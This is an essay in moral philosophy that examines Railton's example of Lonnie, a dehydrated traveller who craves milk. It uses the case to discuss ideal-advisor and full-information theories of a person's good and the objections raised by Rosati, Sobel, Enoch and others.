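# Railton's Lonnie and ideal-advisor accounts of a person's good

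## What happens to Lonnie, and what theory does the case support?

Ideal-advisor accounts of a person's good hold that something is good for you if a fully informed version of you, considering your actual situation, would want you to want it. Peter Railton set out one of the best-known of these accounts in *Moral Realism* (1986). He illustrated it with Lonnie, an imaginary traveller who craves a glass of milk when clear fluids would do him more good. "Good" here means non-moral good, which is what benefits a person as distinct from what is morally right. Getting away with a burglary, for example, might be good for the burglar in this sense.

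The simplest theory identifies a person's non-moral good with whatever the person wants. Thomas Hobbes wrote something close to that in the seventeenth century, and the idea is attractive because it needs no mysterious property of goodness beyond human wanting. But people often want things that harm them. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) gives the example of someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) imagines a woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. People can also have no desire for things that would be good for them. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, yet love it on the first bite.

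All these people lack some piece of knowledge, and the natural solution is to imagine that they have it. Philosophers use the term "idealization" for replacing a person's actual wants with the wants they would have under improved conditions. On a full-information account, a person's good depends on what they would want if fully informed. Long after this approach was introduced, David Enoch objected that such theories have no good rationale for idealizing.

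### Earlier answers

John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* contains an earlier, related idea. Mill wanted to rank pleasures by quality as well as amount, and his test was the preference of people who had experienced both pleasures. If all or almost all of them prefer one, leaving aside any feeling of moral obligation, that one is more desirable. If they disagree, the majority decides. The contented pig and the contented fool don't count as judges because they know only one side of the comparison. Sobel credits Mill's test with helping to inspire the later full-information accounts. A large difference is that Mill's "competent judges" are mostly other people, so a person with unusual tastes may be outvoted.

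Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, came much closer to the modern theory. He started from Hobbes's definition and objected that a man may want champagne that he knows will disagree with him, or revenge when he knows he has more to gain from reconciliation. He thought the drinker foresees the bad effects but does not feel them in advance, so they don't weaken the desire as they should. He therefore suggested that the desirable is what a person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what having it would be like.

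Something can turn out as a person expected and still have bad consequences, so Sidgwick also defined a person's good on the whole as what he would want and seek now if he accurately foresaw, and fully imagined, the consequences of every course of action open to him. The definition says "now" because some conduct spoils a person's later desires, and a man who sinks into "the life of a contented pig" will not regret it. Sidgwick remarked that this definition involves no value judgement, only facts about what someone would want. He ultimately preferred to define a person's good as what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason, which makes a demand of reason part of the definition.

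In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls took up Sidgwick's idea and described a person's good in terms of the plan of life he would choose after careful deliberation, knowing the relevant facts. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), asked which desires would survive if the person repeatedly and vividly brought the available information to mind. Railton acknowledges a debt to Brandt but fears that Brandt would find much of the result wrong-headed. More recently, Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that informed-preference theories are more plausible than their critics maintain.

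### Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus

Lonnie is in a foreign country and feels miserable. He wants to feel better and settle his stomach, and he craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He is homesick, but he is also dehydrated without knowing it, which is common among tourists and hard to detect by introspection. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen his dehydration. Drinking plenty of clear fluids would soon improve his condition and also help with his homesickness, but he would find them distasteful.

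Railton begins with what Lonnie actually wants. He calls any want, conscious or not, a subjective interest, and compares it to taste. Sugar is sweet to someone because in ordinary circumstances it produces a certain sensation in that person, and it does so because of facts about the sugar, the taster and the setting. Similarly, Lonnie craves milk because of facts about milk, about Lonnie and about being unwell far from home. But wants with a real basis can still reflect ignorance or confusion, and a want that Lonnie would disown if he knew more does little to show that milk is good for him.

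Railton takes the person, A, and constructs an idealized counterpart, A+, who in Lonnie's case is Lonnie-Plus. A+ has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, psychology, abilities, circumstances and history, and of the relevant laws of nature. A+ also has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and makes no mistakes in reasoning from ends to means. Railton does not stipulate that A+ is kind or has good taste, and he does not correct A's ends directly. A+ may come to want different things from A, but only through knowing more and thinking better.

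A+ then considers what he would want himself to want, or more generally to seek, if he were in A's actual condition and circumstances. The answer is what Railton calls A's objectified subjective interest. Lonnie-Plus knows about the dehydration, what milk would do, and how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids. Given all this, he might come to desire that in Lonnie's place he would want clear liquids rather than milk, or at least would act in a way that would satisfy such a want. The last clause allows for a Lonnie who never acquires a taste for clear liquids but drinks them anyway.

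### Why the informed self gives advice

Railton explains in a footnote why he does not ask the simpler question of what A+ wants for A+. Full information changes a person's situation and removes some wants that came from ignorance. For example, A+ presumably wants no more information, since there is none left to get, but A may be much better off with more.

Someone who wants to see a film this evening but doesn't know when it starts would benefit from looking up the times. An informed version of that person already knows the times and has no wish to look them up. If a person's good were whatever their informed self wanted for itself, it would not include looking up the times. The problem goes away if the informed self instead considers what to want in the ignorant person's place.

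Shemmer describes a similar difficulty with tastes and abilities. An uneducated labourer has a fully informed counterpart who has learned mathematics and enjoys proving complicated theorems. The counterpart's wish to spend the evening on a hard problem has little to do with what would make the labourer's life good. A full-information account becomes an ideal-advisor account when it asks the counterpart to advise the labourer, which is meant to keep the counterpart's wishes for his own evening from determining the labourer's good.

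It is demanding for A+, who must use full knowledge to work out what to want in a position where he would lack that knowledge. Railton admits that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside his own present desires while doing this. He treats this as a problem of measurement. Giving people the information that would reveal their interests may disturb what one hoped to observe, just as surveying people's preferences, or merely reflecting on one's own, tends to affect the preferences that result. He thinks this calls for caution in attributing interests to people, and for some theory of how large the disturbance is, but does not justify scepticism about interests.

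### What makes the interest real

Railton holds that Lonnie's good depends on facts about Lonnie, not on the wishes of Lonnie-Plus, who does not exist. These facts, which Railton calls the reduction basis, are Lonnie's existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, the consequences of staying dehydrated, the effects of various drinks, and which of them he can get. Lonnie-Plus would arrive at his view by considering these facts. They give Lonnie an objective interest in clear liquids, whether or not anyone knows of them. That interest explains why Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want the liquids, not the other way around.

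The order of explanation matters to Railton because he wants to show that values can be real in the way that the objects of science are. For him, something real must exist independently of whether we think it does, or even have good reason to think so. It must also be able to interact with us, and so shape our perceptions, thought and action. Dehydration can affect a traveller in this way by making him ill, which an imaginary advisor's wishes cannot do.

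Another footnote draws an analogy with physics. Uranium atoms decay at random, but a person can estimate the probability that a sample will decay at a certain rate. Suppose that someone who knew all the laws of physics and the relevant initial conditions would estimate this probability at one fifth. According to Railton, physical facts about the sample, together with the laws of quantum mechanics, give the event an objective probability of one fifth, which explains the informed person's estimate. It would be odd to claim that the event has this probability because an informed person would assign it. Similarly, the facts that make something in Lonnie's interest explain why Lonnie-Plus would favor it.

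The analogy makes the direction of explanation clear, but it is less helpful in deciding which facts belong in the reduction basis. A physicist can describe the uranium and work out the probability without mentioning an informed judge, whereas Railton identifies the reduction basis as the facts A+ would use to decide what to want for A. Without Lonnie-Plus, something else would have to explain why the state of Lonnie's stomach bears on his good and the colour of his luggage does not. Railton hopes that a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs could eventually make the imaginary advisor unnecessary, provided that A+ has definite wants.

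With objective interests in hand, the definition of non-moral good is short: something is non-morally good for A exactly when it would satisfy an objective interest of A. Informally, Railton writes, a person's good is "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing". Several refinements follow:

- The definition applies at a particular time, because the facts in the reduction basis can change.
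- A+ can rank the possibilities for A, so A's actual wants may come nearer to what is best for A or fall further from it. Ties are possible, in which case more than one course is equally best.
- Something is intrinsically good for A if it is in A's objective interest without reference to any other objective interest. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie only as a means.
- People may differ in their intrinsic interests, and some may need things that others find repulsive in order to flourish. Railton prefers to criticize such things as immoral or aesthetically worthless, and does not insist that they could never be good for anyone.

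### Tad, 7-Up and learning without insight

If objective interests are real, they ought to explain something. Railton introduces Tad, a traveller in the same condition as Lonnie who wants clear liquids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie remains listless. Both men acted on their wants, but Tad's wants better matched his interests, perhaps because he knew the standard treatment for dehydration, or perhaps by luck. If he knew, people would ordinarily say that he "knew what was good for him". Beliefs about one's interests could not explain the difference in the same way, because Lonnie would have felt no better for being convinced that he needed milk.

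A sceptic might object that what the two men drank explains the whole difference, and that appealing to their interests adds nothing. Railton replies that valence, the capacity of atoms to combine with others, reduces to facts about atomic structure, yet chemists still use it to explain a great deal. He concedes that valence can do this because it is backed by a powerful theory, and that interests would need a theory too. He begins that theory with what he calls the wants/interests mechanism, and continues Lonnie's story to show how it works.

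Lonnie gives in to his craving for milk and feels much worse. Still longing for something familiar, he sees a 7-Up sign in a shop window and drinks two lukewarm bottles. Within a few hours his mood is improving. He buys more to drink at his hotel and wakes the next morning feeling much better. The next time he falls ill abroad, he has some tendency, possibly just a superstitious one, to look for 7-Up. If he can't find any, he may settle for a local lime soda or even the mineral water he used to scorn. After enough trips, he has a real desire for clear liquids when he feels this way and an aversion to milk. His desires have moved closer to his interests without his needing to learn that he was dehydrated.

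The mechanism is trial and error, which tends to preserve wants whose satisfaction turns out well. Railton thinks it applies beyond bodily needs. For example, a student who expects to become a mathematician but takes courses in both mathematics and philosophy may come to prefer the subject that suits him better. Railton's general argument is evolutionary: wants move human beings more than instincts do, and creatures whose wants never adjusted to their essential interests would not have lasted long. He compares this to the argument that human eyes should be able to detect predators and prey, and grants both the same "breezy plausibility". The account also predicts, with qualifications, that people will ordinarily judge their own interests better than third parties do, and that they will agree most about what is desirable in the areas of life where they are most alike.

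Railton admits that the mechanism often fails. A person's wants may at any time be arbitrarily far from his interests, and he may never have the experiences that would correct them. Railton thinks many people live out a normal life without recognizing some of their most fundamental interests. Learning is less reliable the more indirectly a frustrated interest causes discomfort. Culture helps by passing on what others have learned, but it can also instil wants that conflict with a person's interests. Most human evolution also took place in conditions unlike the present ones.

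Lonnie's second day offers close to the best conditions for learning from experience, because the feedback arrives within hours and he can repeat the experiment on his next trip. When people choose a career or spouse, the evidence is slower and more confusing, and few get many attempts. The mechanism also adjusts Lonnie's wants to what makes him feel better, whereas the theory defines his good as what Lonnie-Plus would want for him. Railton expects these to correlate well, because well-being and ill-being are among the things people care about most, even on reflection. That is plausible for an upset stomach, but the 7-Up story does not test it in cases where feeling better and the advice of A+ might diverge.

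Railton moves from personal good to moral rightness by asking what would be rational from a social point of view that gives equal weight to the objective interests of everyone affected. An action or social arrangement is more or less right depending on how closely it approximates this standard.

### Other theories that recommend the same drink

It is hard to deny that clear fluids would be good for Lonnie. That makes the case a good illustration but limits what it can show. Lonnie already wants to settle his stomach and feel better, and he is mistaken only about how to do it. A well-known example from Bernard Williams has the same structure. A man who wants a gin and tonic is about to mix tonic with petrol because he believes the bottle contains gin. Sobel observes that the only issue in Williams's example is a false belief about the means to a given end.

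Philosophers with very different theories would therefore give Lonnie the same advice. A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure and the absence of pain are good for a person in themselves, would recommend clear fluids because they will relieve his misery. Someone who thinks health is good for people whether or not they want it would recommend them because they will restore his health. A third philosopher might ask only what Lonnie would want for himself if he were fully informed, without mentioning advice. This informed Lonnie is just as dehydrated as the actual one, so he would want clear fluids. The case therefore doesn't support the step from informed wants to advice. Examples like the film times have to support it, because in them the information itself removes the want.

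Even the actual-desire theory may survive Lonnie's craving for milk, which was supposed to refute it. Sobel discusses Donald Hubin's proposal to count only a person's actual intrinsic desires, meaning desires for things the person already wants for their own sake. Lonnie's desire to feel better is plausibly one of these. Clear fluids serve that desire, so the proposal can count them as good for him without appealing to what he would want if he knew more. Heathwood, in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, also defends an actual-desire theory, arguing that ill-informed desires either are not really defective or are defective in a way the theory can accommodate. If Lonnie also wants the milk for its own sake, a defender of actual desires can reply that drinking it would satisfy that desire but frustrate a stronger one, the desire to recover, so the milk would still be bad for him overall.

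Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, suggests why the verdict nevertheless seems to favour Railton. Clear fluids are a means to health, and readers share Lonnie's interest in health, so they guess at once what Lonnie-Plus would want and credit the theory with the answer. Zhuang substitutes a traveller called David, who is also miserable abroad and feels like listening to the radio, which is broadcasting only dull news. He does not know that a music festival is taking place nearby. It is hard to say whether a fully informed David would want him to go without already knowing whether music is good for David in itself.

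Railton can reply that David's objective interests exist whether or not anyone can discover them, and nothing in the example shows otherwise. Still, David's case challenges the theory in a way that Lonnie's does not. Better information might give David a new end, a love of music, and then it matters a great deal whether the informed David's wants determine what is good for the actual David. Lonnie already wants to feel better before he learns anything, and Lonnie-Plus wants the same for him.

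## Why should a better-informed self have authority over me?

Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to drink clear liquids, but Lonnie still wants milk. Even if such a fully informed self is possible, we still need a reason why its opinion should have any authority over him. A wine expert may know far more than you do about what is in your glass, but that knowledge alone gives him no authority over what you enjoy.

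Railton's own answer is psychological. He considers someone who desires a thing but wonders whether it is really part of her good. People usually have this doubt because they suspect that they know too little, or that a few striking features have captivated them. Learning that she would still want herself to want it, given full information and sound reasoning, would presumably ease her doubt, while learning the opposite would add to it. The desire may survive, as cravings do, but if she became vividly convinced that full reflection did not support it, she would presumably feel this to be "a count against acting upon the desire".

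Railton grants that neither reason nor logic may require her to feel this. He is content if the adjustment is "merely psychological", because naturalistic theories of value take such phenomena as basic. He also accepts an instrumental conception of rationality, on which a person's reasons for acting come from that person's ends. He borrows from Hume a "sensible knave" who agrees that his own attitude is unjust and adds, "But what is that to me?" In Railton's view, the knave understands justice perfectly well but lacks the ends that would give him a reason to be just.

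It would be much stranger to say the same about your own good. In *Facts and Values*, also from 1986, Railton looked for an account of a person's good that would not be "intolerably alienating". Sobel quotes this phrase and takes it to allow that something can be good for you even if you don't already want it, as long as it would motivate you if you understood your options more accurately.

### An advisor with other sympathies

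Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), argued that an informed self's advice may fail to connect with the actual person. She starts from internalism about a person's good, the view that nothing is good for a person unless it connects with what that person does or could care about. Shemmer quotes two versions of what she thinks this requires. In the stronger version, the information that you would desire something for yourself under ideal conditions must "have pull for you", even if the thing itself still doesn't appeal to you. The weaker version requires only that you would care about the fact that it would arouse your concern under those conditions. Neither version requires you to want the thing now, but both require the advisor's opinion to matter to you.

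Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, describes a person who freely points out her friends' faults and failures. To fully understand how uncomfortable this makes them, her ideal advisor must empathize with them, which requires an emotional capacity the person herself may lack. The advisor would then presumably want her to keep quiet. But she may care no more about this than someone who hates chocolate would care that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to order black bottom pie.

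Railton can handle the pie example, because an advisor who puts himself in the person's place would know that she hates chocolate. The tactless friend is a harder case, because the advisor's new sympathy affects what he thinks is worth wanting in her place, and learning more about her won't remove that effect. Rosati also worried that becoming fully informed might change someone so much that she developed repugnant traits. The actual person could then deny that the advisor was her.

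Rosati was unsure how much that denial mattered. She thought the advisor need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, and that we can accept an informed standpoint as authoritative as long as it addresses the concerns that made us look for one. That seems right, and it explains why Lonnie, who wants to feel better, should listen to Lonnie-Plus, who knows how he can. If the tactless person has begun to wonder why her friends no longer call, her advisor can address her concern too. If she has never wondered and never would, it is hard to see what concern of hers the advice could address.

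As Norlin says, it is an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisors wanted for them. Railton's claims about what people would "presumably" feel can also be tested empirically.

Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the full-information account against Rosati. Rosati had objected that the account identifies a person with her current motives, and so cannot properly address the question of what kind of person to be, since someone may hold an ideal that conflicts with those motives. Beaulieu replies by counting personal ideals among the motives. A person who wishes she were kinder then already has a motive that an empathetic advisor can appeal to. Beaulieu also argues that full information would change a person's motives for the better, so these changes don't undermine the advisor's authority.

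Counting ideals as motives helps explain the better-informed self's authority over people who have the relevant ideal, but not over a tactless person who has no wish to be kinder. The claim about beneficial changes is harder to defend. A full-information theorist who measures benefit by what the informed person would want assumes that the informed person has the right to judge, which Rosati questions. Any other measure of benefit would need its own defence.

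One could also reject Rosati's starting point, internalism about a person's good. Sarch (2010) examines five of her arguments for it and argues that none succeeds. If something can benefit a person who is incapable of caring about it, then the tactless person's indifference shows nothing about her good. But Railton cannot easily reject internalism, because he too wanted to avoid alienation.

A compromise might suit him better. Rosati later proposed "two-tier" internalism. Sobel describes it as relying on the desires we would have under conditions we ourselves find authoritative, at least when sober and aware. Norlin thinks she might also accept a theory that limits the advisor to what the person is capable of knowing. On either proposal, the advisor might know less than A+, but the actual person would have more reason to trust the advisor.

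### What does the advisor go by?

An informed self needs some basis for its advice, even if the actual self is eager to follow it. Shemmer imagines John, who would like his neighbour to clean their common path more often. John's wish reflects his own goals, so we can't infer from it what would be good for the neighbour. An informed self may likewise have different goals from the actual self. If the informed self wanted a life of leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, we would suspect a perverse wish to see the actual self suffer rather than conclude that hard work was good for him.

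The obvious remedy, making the advisor benevolent, is circular, because being benevolent towards someone means aiming at that person's well-being, which the theory is meant to define. Shemmer finds the same circularity in a subtler proposal, where an advisor with a trained palate wants fancy wine for himself but leaves out of his advice anything his counterpart would not enjoy. This advisor is using pleasure or well-being as his standard.

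Railton has a reply to the example of the neighbour. John wants something from another person, whereas A+ asks what he would want to want if he were in A's position. Ordinary self-concern might then take the place of benevolence. But A+ still has to bring some set of concerns to A's position. If he brings only A's existing concerns, he can find better means to A's ends but never a new end. If he brings his own, he is again like the tactless person's empathetic advisor. Railton does not explain how to combine the two sets of concerns.

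Shemmer looks for a reading of Railton that avoids these problems. He first tests a literal reading on a man who dislikes bitter lemonade but is about to drink some because he thinks it is gin. The man's advisor wants him not to want it. But if the man's desire changed on the spot, without his learning anything, the change would have no connection with his plans and thoughts a moment earlier. Shemmer argues that a reasonable advisor would not normally want anyone to make such a psychological leap. The advisor could instead imagine the man with all the relevant information, but this would turn the man into the advisor and make asking for advice pointless.

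According to Shemmer, the most promising version restricts the advisor to desires that the advisee could rationally adopt on learning that the advisor wanted him to have them. There must be a justification that he, or someone he has reason to trust, could in principle understand. This works well for Williams's drinker with the glass of petrol, because someone could show him what is in the glass and he doesn't want to die.

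This analysis of well-being works badly for a man who wants to see the latest Bond film, goes, and has a terrible time. He would have loved a good drama, and his informed self knows this from experience. But the man wanted a good action film and the Bond film is one, so Shemmer thinks that no information available to him could justify choosing the drama instead. In a more extreme example, a homophobe's informed self gets stuck on an island for two weeks with a gay man and comes away wanting to move to San Francisco. The informed self thinks that prejudice is keeping the homophobe from being happier, and most readers will agree. But if the homophobe heard about this, he could only suppose that the isolation had driven his informed self mad. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either the analysis or our intuitions about such cases.

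That conclusion depends on a strict view of what the advisor may use. Shemmer argues that a preference makes something good only for the person who has it, so an informed self's love of vanilla ice cream cannot make vanilla good for someone who has only ever eaten chocolate. But full-information theorists think it can, and Shemmer's argument assumes that it can't. Shemmer also refuses to let the advisor appeal to the filmgoer's desire for pleasure, because part of the appeal of desire theories is that they explain what pleasure is. Railton doesn't promise such an explanation in *Moral Realism*. He mentions pleasure and pain as internal states that evolution has probably linked to helpful and harmful behaviour, and an advisor could use a man's wish for an enjoyable evening like any other fact about him. A+ would still need a standard for deciding how much enjoyment matters compared with everything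 else the man might want.

Zhuang raises a related objection with the example of David, the traveller near the music festival. If only the informed David can tell what he would want for the actual David, Zhuang argues, then David's good depends on what David thinks is good for him, and the account risks becoming circular. Observers might instead infer what the informed David would want from the actual David's love of music, but then his good depends on his present state of mind and lacks the independence Railton wanted. Or they might predict that full information would make David a music lover, but Zhuang sees no reason for the actual David to go to the festival on that basis, since he may not care for music.

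The complaint about independence is weaker than it looks. Railton says the value he describes is human value and exists only because humans do. He needs it to be independent of what people think about it, but it can still depend on their psychology. He points out that a person's weight and income depend on past choices, but merely wanting them to be different doesn't change them. David's love of music could be a fact of this kind. As for circularity, Railton can again reply that David's interests do not depend on whether anyone can discover them.

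The David who has no feeling for music is a more troubling case, and a lot depends on why he has none. If he would be enchanted five minutes after arriving, he is merely inexperienced, and the festival suits him as he is. If he could enjoy it only after years of musical education, it is natural to say that the festival would do nothing for him tonight, and a sensible advisor would not send him. But this advisor is judging by what David is able to enjoy, and Railton has not said that an advisor should.

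### The watch and the ice cream

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks what reason there could be to consult an informed self. As Sobel sets out the argument, it makes sense to check a watch's battery and have its mechanism cleaned before relying on it, because the time does not depend on the watch and a watch in good order is more likely to be right. If the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be correct, so there would be no reason, or at least not this one, to check the battery. Similarly, if desires help us detect what is good, it makes sense to improve the conditions in which people form them. But subjectivists believe that desires make things good, and Enoch thinks this leaves them with no reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones.

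Enoch wants a reason to appeal to informed desires beyond the fact that they give more plausible answers, because many possible theories could match our judgements. David Lewis had suggested that ordinary practice supplies one. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our desires more when we know their objects well. Enoch replies that ordinary people are realists about value, perhaps mistakenly, and that they follow this practice because they think it helps them detect a value that is already there.

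Enoch concedes that his arguments don't show revisionary theorists to be idealizing without a reason. These theorists hold that ordinary thinking about value is partly confused, and they propose a replacement that keeps its central parts. Sobel points out that this concession weakens Enoch's conclusion considerably, because Brandt, Lewis, Williams and Railton all offered their theories in this revisionary spirit.

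Sobel thinks that subjectivists have a good reason to idealize even without the concession. Suppose a tester wants to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The tester has the taster cleanse her palate between samples, keeps her about equally hungry for each, and varies the order so that lingering toothpaste does not spoil the same flavour every time. All this can be done double-blind, with no view about which flavour should win. These precautions help the taster detect what each flavour is already like to eat, but they do not presuppose that one flavour is already the best for her, whatever she turns out to prefer.

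Sobel claims that information about a person's options serves to direct her desires at those options as they really are. A desire that rests on a false picture is, in a sense, a desire for the option as the person imagines it. For example, a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart wants a happy marriage to him, but no such marriage is possible. Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose informed desires in order to get the answers they already wanted. Critics often complain that nobody can know much about what a fully informed self would want, which would make it hard to use one to reach a chosen answer.

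Marko Jurjako, in *Normative Reasons*, answers Enoch by comparing values with colours. Even if an object's colour depends on how it looks to people, we can still specify which viewing conditions count. A white shirt looks orange under a sodium street lamp, but nobody thinks it has changed colour. According to Jurjako, our talk about reasons presupposes only that we can misrepresent them, and a theory that bases reasons on our responses can allow for that.

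Enoch also argued that subjectivists should favour actual desires by default. Railton wanted a person's good to suit that person, and Enoch takes this to mean the person as she is, not her ideal advisor. Sobel replies that you need not feel alienated from something merely because you didn't know you would like it. If he would love butter pecan ice cream on trying it, then it suits him now. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to the child's own tastes. Sobel thinks only a "genuinely weird person" visiting a town would avoid asking locals about restaurants for fear of acquiring alien desires. Enoch's default also seems poorly suited to protecting a person from alienation, because it gives authority to all her actual desires, including the ones she disowns.

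Sobel's examples are persuasive, but they mostly involve people who already want to enjoy their food. A referee similarly suggested to him that the tasting only tells the taster how to get an enjoyment she already wanted. Sobel answers that Enoch cannot use this objection, because Enoch said that Hubin's proposal to count only intrinsic desires needed a justification just as much as idealization does.

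Sobel's answer to Enoch is fair, but it doesn't show why information should have authority over what a person wants for its own sake. To show that, Sobel relies on the idea that an informed desire is more truly a desire for its object. But a tactless person could admit that her advisor understands kindness better than she does and still ask why the advisor's fondness for it should count as hers. Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel either, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

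Sobel's argument also justifies less idealization than Railton uses. To know what an option would be like, a person needs accurate imagination and some relevant facts, but not the complete knowledge that Railton gives A+.

### Which facts count?

Enoch's challenge applies to Railton in an unusual way. Railton holds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie, not because Lonnie-Plus wants him to drink them. Lonnie-Plus's information helps him detect something that is true anyway, much as a working watch shows the correct time. Railton can therefore justify idealizing in the way Enoch finds natural. But this leaves open what determines which facts bear on Lonnie's good.

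A fact might count because it would influence what Lonnie-Plus wants for Lonnie. Enoch can then ask why Lonnie-Plus's reactions should decide this rather than Lonnie's own. Alternatively, a fact might count because it affects Lonnie's health, enjoyment or existing aims. But then the real theory of Lonnie's good would be about those things, and Lonnie-Plus would just be someone who knows a lot about his good.

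Railton's text suggests that wants determine which facts are relevant to a person's good. In a footnote, he says that "interest" is not quite the right word, and that "positive-valence-making characteristic", meaning a feature that makes someone react favourably, would be more accurate but cumbersome. His comparison with sugar also supports this reading. Sugar's chemistry helps explain its taste, but sugar and saccharin are chemically very different, and we call both sweet because of how they taste. Similarly, Lonnie's dehydration can explain why Lonnie-Plus wants him to have clear liquids, while the wants of Lonnie-Plus explain why dehydration counts as relevant to Lonnie's good. Railton can accept both explanations. Even the general theory of desire he hopes for, which would make the imaginary advisor unnecessary, would identify the relevant facts by their effect on what people want.

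Railton has to explain why informed reactions matter more than actual ones. His best answer is the psychological one he gave at the start, that people regret acting on wants that rest on ignorance, and tend to feel less bound by a want when they learn that they would lose it if fully informed. Enoch could reply that people feel this way because they think they are detecting an independent value. But besides describing what people already think, Railton wants to show how evaluation could function within an empirical theory, and he challenges sceptics to offer something as plausible and useful. This makes his theory close to the revisionary kind for which Enoch made an exception.

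On this defence, the advisor's authority depends on how people actually respond to informed advice. Lonnie would probably respond well, because he wants to recover. But suppose the tactless person accepts that her advisor wants her to be kinder, yet has no desire to be. If kindness is still good for her, she can say about her own good what the knave says about justice. If Railton instead insists that a person's good must not be alien to her, it is doubtful that her advisor has identified it.

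## Does each person have one fully informed self that could compare possible lives?

Lonnie-Plus has an easy task, because Lonnie will be much the same person tomorrow whichever drink he chooses. Someone deciding whether to emigrate, have a child or enter a monastery is choosing between lives that would change what she cares about. Her informed self would have to compare those lives to advise her, and it is unclear whose preferences it should use.

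In a footnote, Railton raised a similar doubt about whether the description of A+, together with the psychology of desire, is definite enough to settle what A+ would want. He suggested two ways to begin an answer but didn't claim to have a full one.

We seem to know how small changes in belief would affect what people want. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would stop wanting to act on his craving. A very large change in belief can consist of many small ones, so perhaps we can reach Lonnie-Plus one step at a time. Railton admits that this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, which he calls a big "if".

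He also observes that people who want very different careers usually have very different beliefs, and that as their beliefs become more alike, their desires tend to as well. If the description of A+ fixed everything A+ believes, it might also fix most of what A+ wants. Railton calls this another big "if". The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because desires also influence beliefs. A teenager who longs to go to sea reads about ships, but her brother may read the same books and remain just as keen on farming.

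### Living one life after another

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that full-information accounts were unworkable. These accounts need an informed self who can judge all the lives open to a person. Sobel thought that you cannot properly judge some lives without living them, and that living one life can leave you unable to experience another as you otherwise would have. Fifteen years later, he defended informed desires against Enoch.

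Sobel later illustrated the problem with first kisses. A person who has never kissed anyone needs an advisor who knows what a given first kiss would be like for them. But an advisor who has already tried many possible first kisses can no longer find this out about the next one.

On the "serial" model, the informed self lives one life after another and remembers them all. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, uses the assassination of John F. Kennedy to illustrate the difficulty with this model. If several of the lives include 1963, the news will shock the informed self only the first time. In each later life, she won't react as the person actually living it would, so she won't learn what that life is like.

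The order in which an informed self experiences the lives could also reverse its final ranking. Suppose Ines is twenty and can either take over her grandparents' farm or become an engineer on cargo ships. If her informed self lives the farm life first, she grows attached to the place and to neighbours she has known for decades. When she then goes to sea, every departure feels like a loss, and she gives the farm 8 points and the sea 3. If she goes to sea first, she comes to love the engines and the solitude, and the farm feels cramped afterwards. She then gives the sea 6 points and the farm 4. Both versions of Ines have lived both lives, but the first would advise her to take the farm and the second would advise her to go to sea.

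If we average the scores, the farm gets 6 and the sea gets 4.5, so Ines should farm. But the scores come from two people with different values, and a point may not mean the same to both. If we multiply the second set by four, the sea gets 24 and the farm 16, which represents the same preference as before. The averages are now 12 for the farm and 13.5 for the sea, so Ines should become an engineer. We would need a common scale for the two informed selves to choose between these calculations, and we can't derive one from their preferences alone.

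### Living each life and forgetting it

Sobel considered amnesia the most plausible remedy. The informed self lives a life, forgets it completely, and begins the next uninfluenced by it. After she has lived them all, her memories return and she compares the lives. Ines's informed self would start both the farm life and the sea life with the outlook Ines has at twenty.

Once the memories come back, the person who remembers the farm also remembers decades at sea, so her outlook differs from that of the woman who lived only on the farm. She may recall being content there but be unable to appreciate why. Sobel argued that this difference could make her a poor judge of the lives she had lived.

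He also suggested that the process might drive her mad. Stipulating that the advisor stays sane may not solve this, because anyone similar enough to Ines to set the standard for her good might go mad. In that case, she would have no suitable advisor.

The worry about madness seems to depend on the informed self being an ordinary person with too many memories, whereas Railton gives A+ unlimited powers of thought and imagination. In a 2006 doctoral thesis, Anton Tupa questioned whether an advisor needs all this experience, arguing that it could assess a life from factual knowledge without adopting the point of view of the person living it.

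If Tupa is right, the informed self doesn't need amnesia. But full-information theorists had a reason to require more than factual knowledge. Sidgwick's champagne drinker knows he will feel ill and wants the champagne anyway. Railton, for his part, requires A+'s knowledge to be vivid. The more vividly an advisor must know each life, the harder it is to see how she could know all of them at once.

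### Conflicting advice and a preference for death

Sobel's other two objections apply even if the informed self can remember everything accurately. One is that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has many informed selves, who may disagree. Campbell imagines a woman called Susan and asks whether we should idealize her at five, at twenty or at her present age of fifty. If we instead idealize her at the end of her life, when she has the most experience, there are an enormous number of possible Susans, since she could still live in many different ways.

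Sobel thought that choosing one of a person's fully informed selves would be arbitrary, and that combining their advice would require a way to weigh it. It would take a substantial argument to show that they would all agree.

Railton has some defence here, because his definition applies at a particular time. If Ines is choosing at twenty, consulting an informed version of her twenty-year-old self is not arbitrary. But the older Ines will live with the result, and her informed self may judge it differently. Railton says in another footnote that changes in a person's interests over time raise issues he cannot discuss there.

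Sobel's last objection is that an informed self might think the actual person would be better off dead. Having known much better lives, she might see the actual life as we would see our own future after an accident that caused severe mental damage. Sobel accepts that death may sometimes be best for someone, but he worries that the informed self would be reacting to the contrast with those better lives rather than to how good or bad the actual life is.

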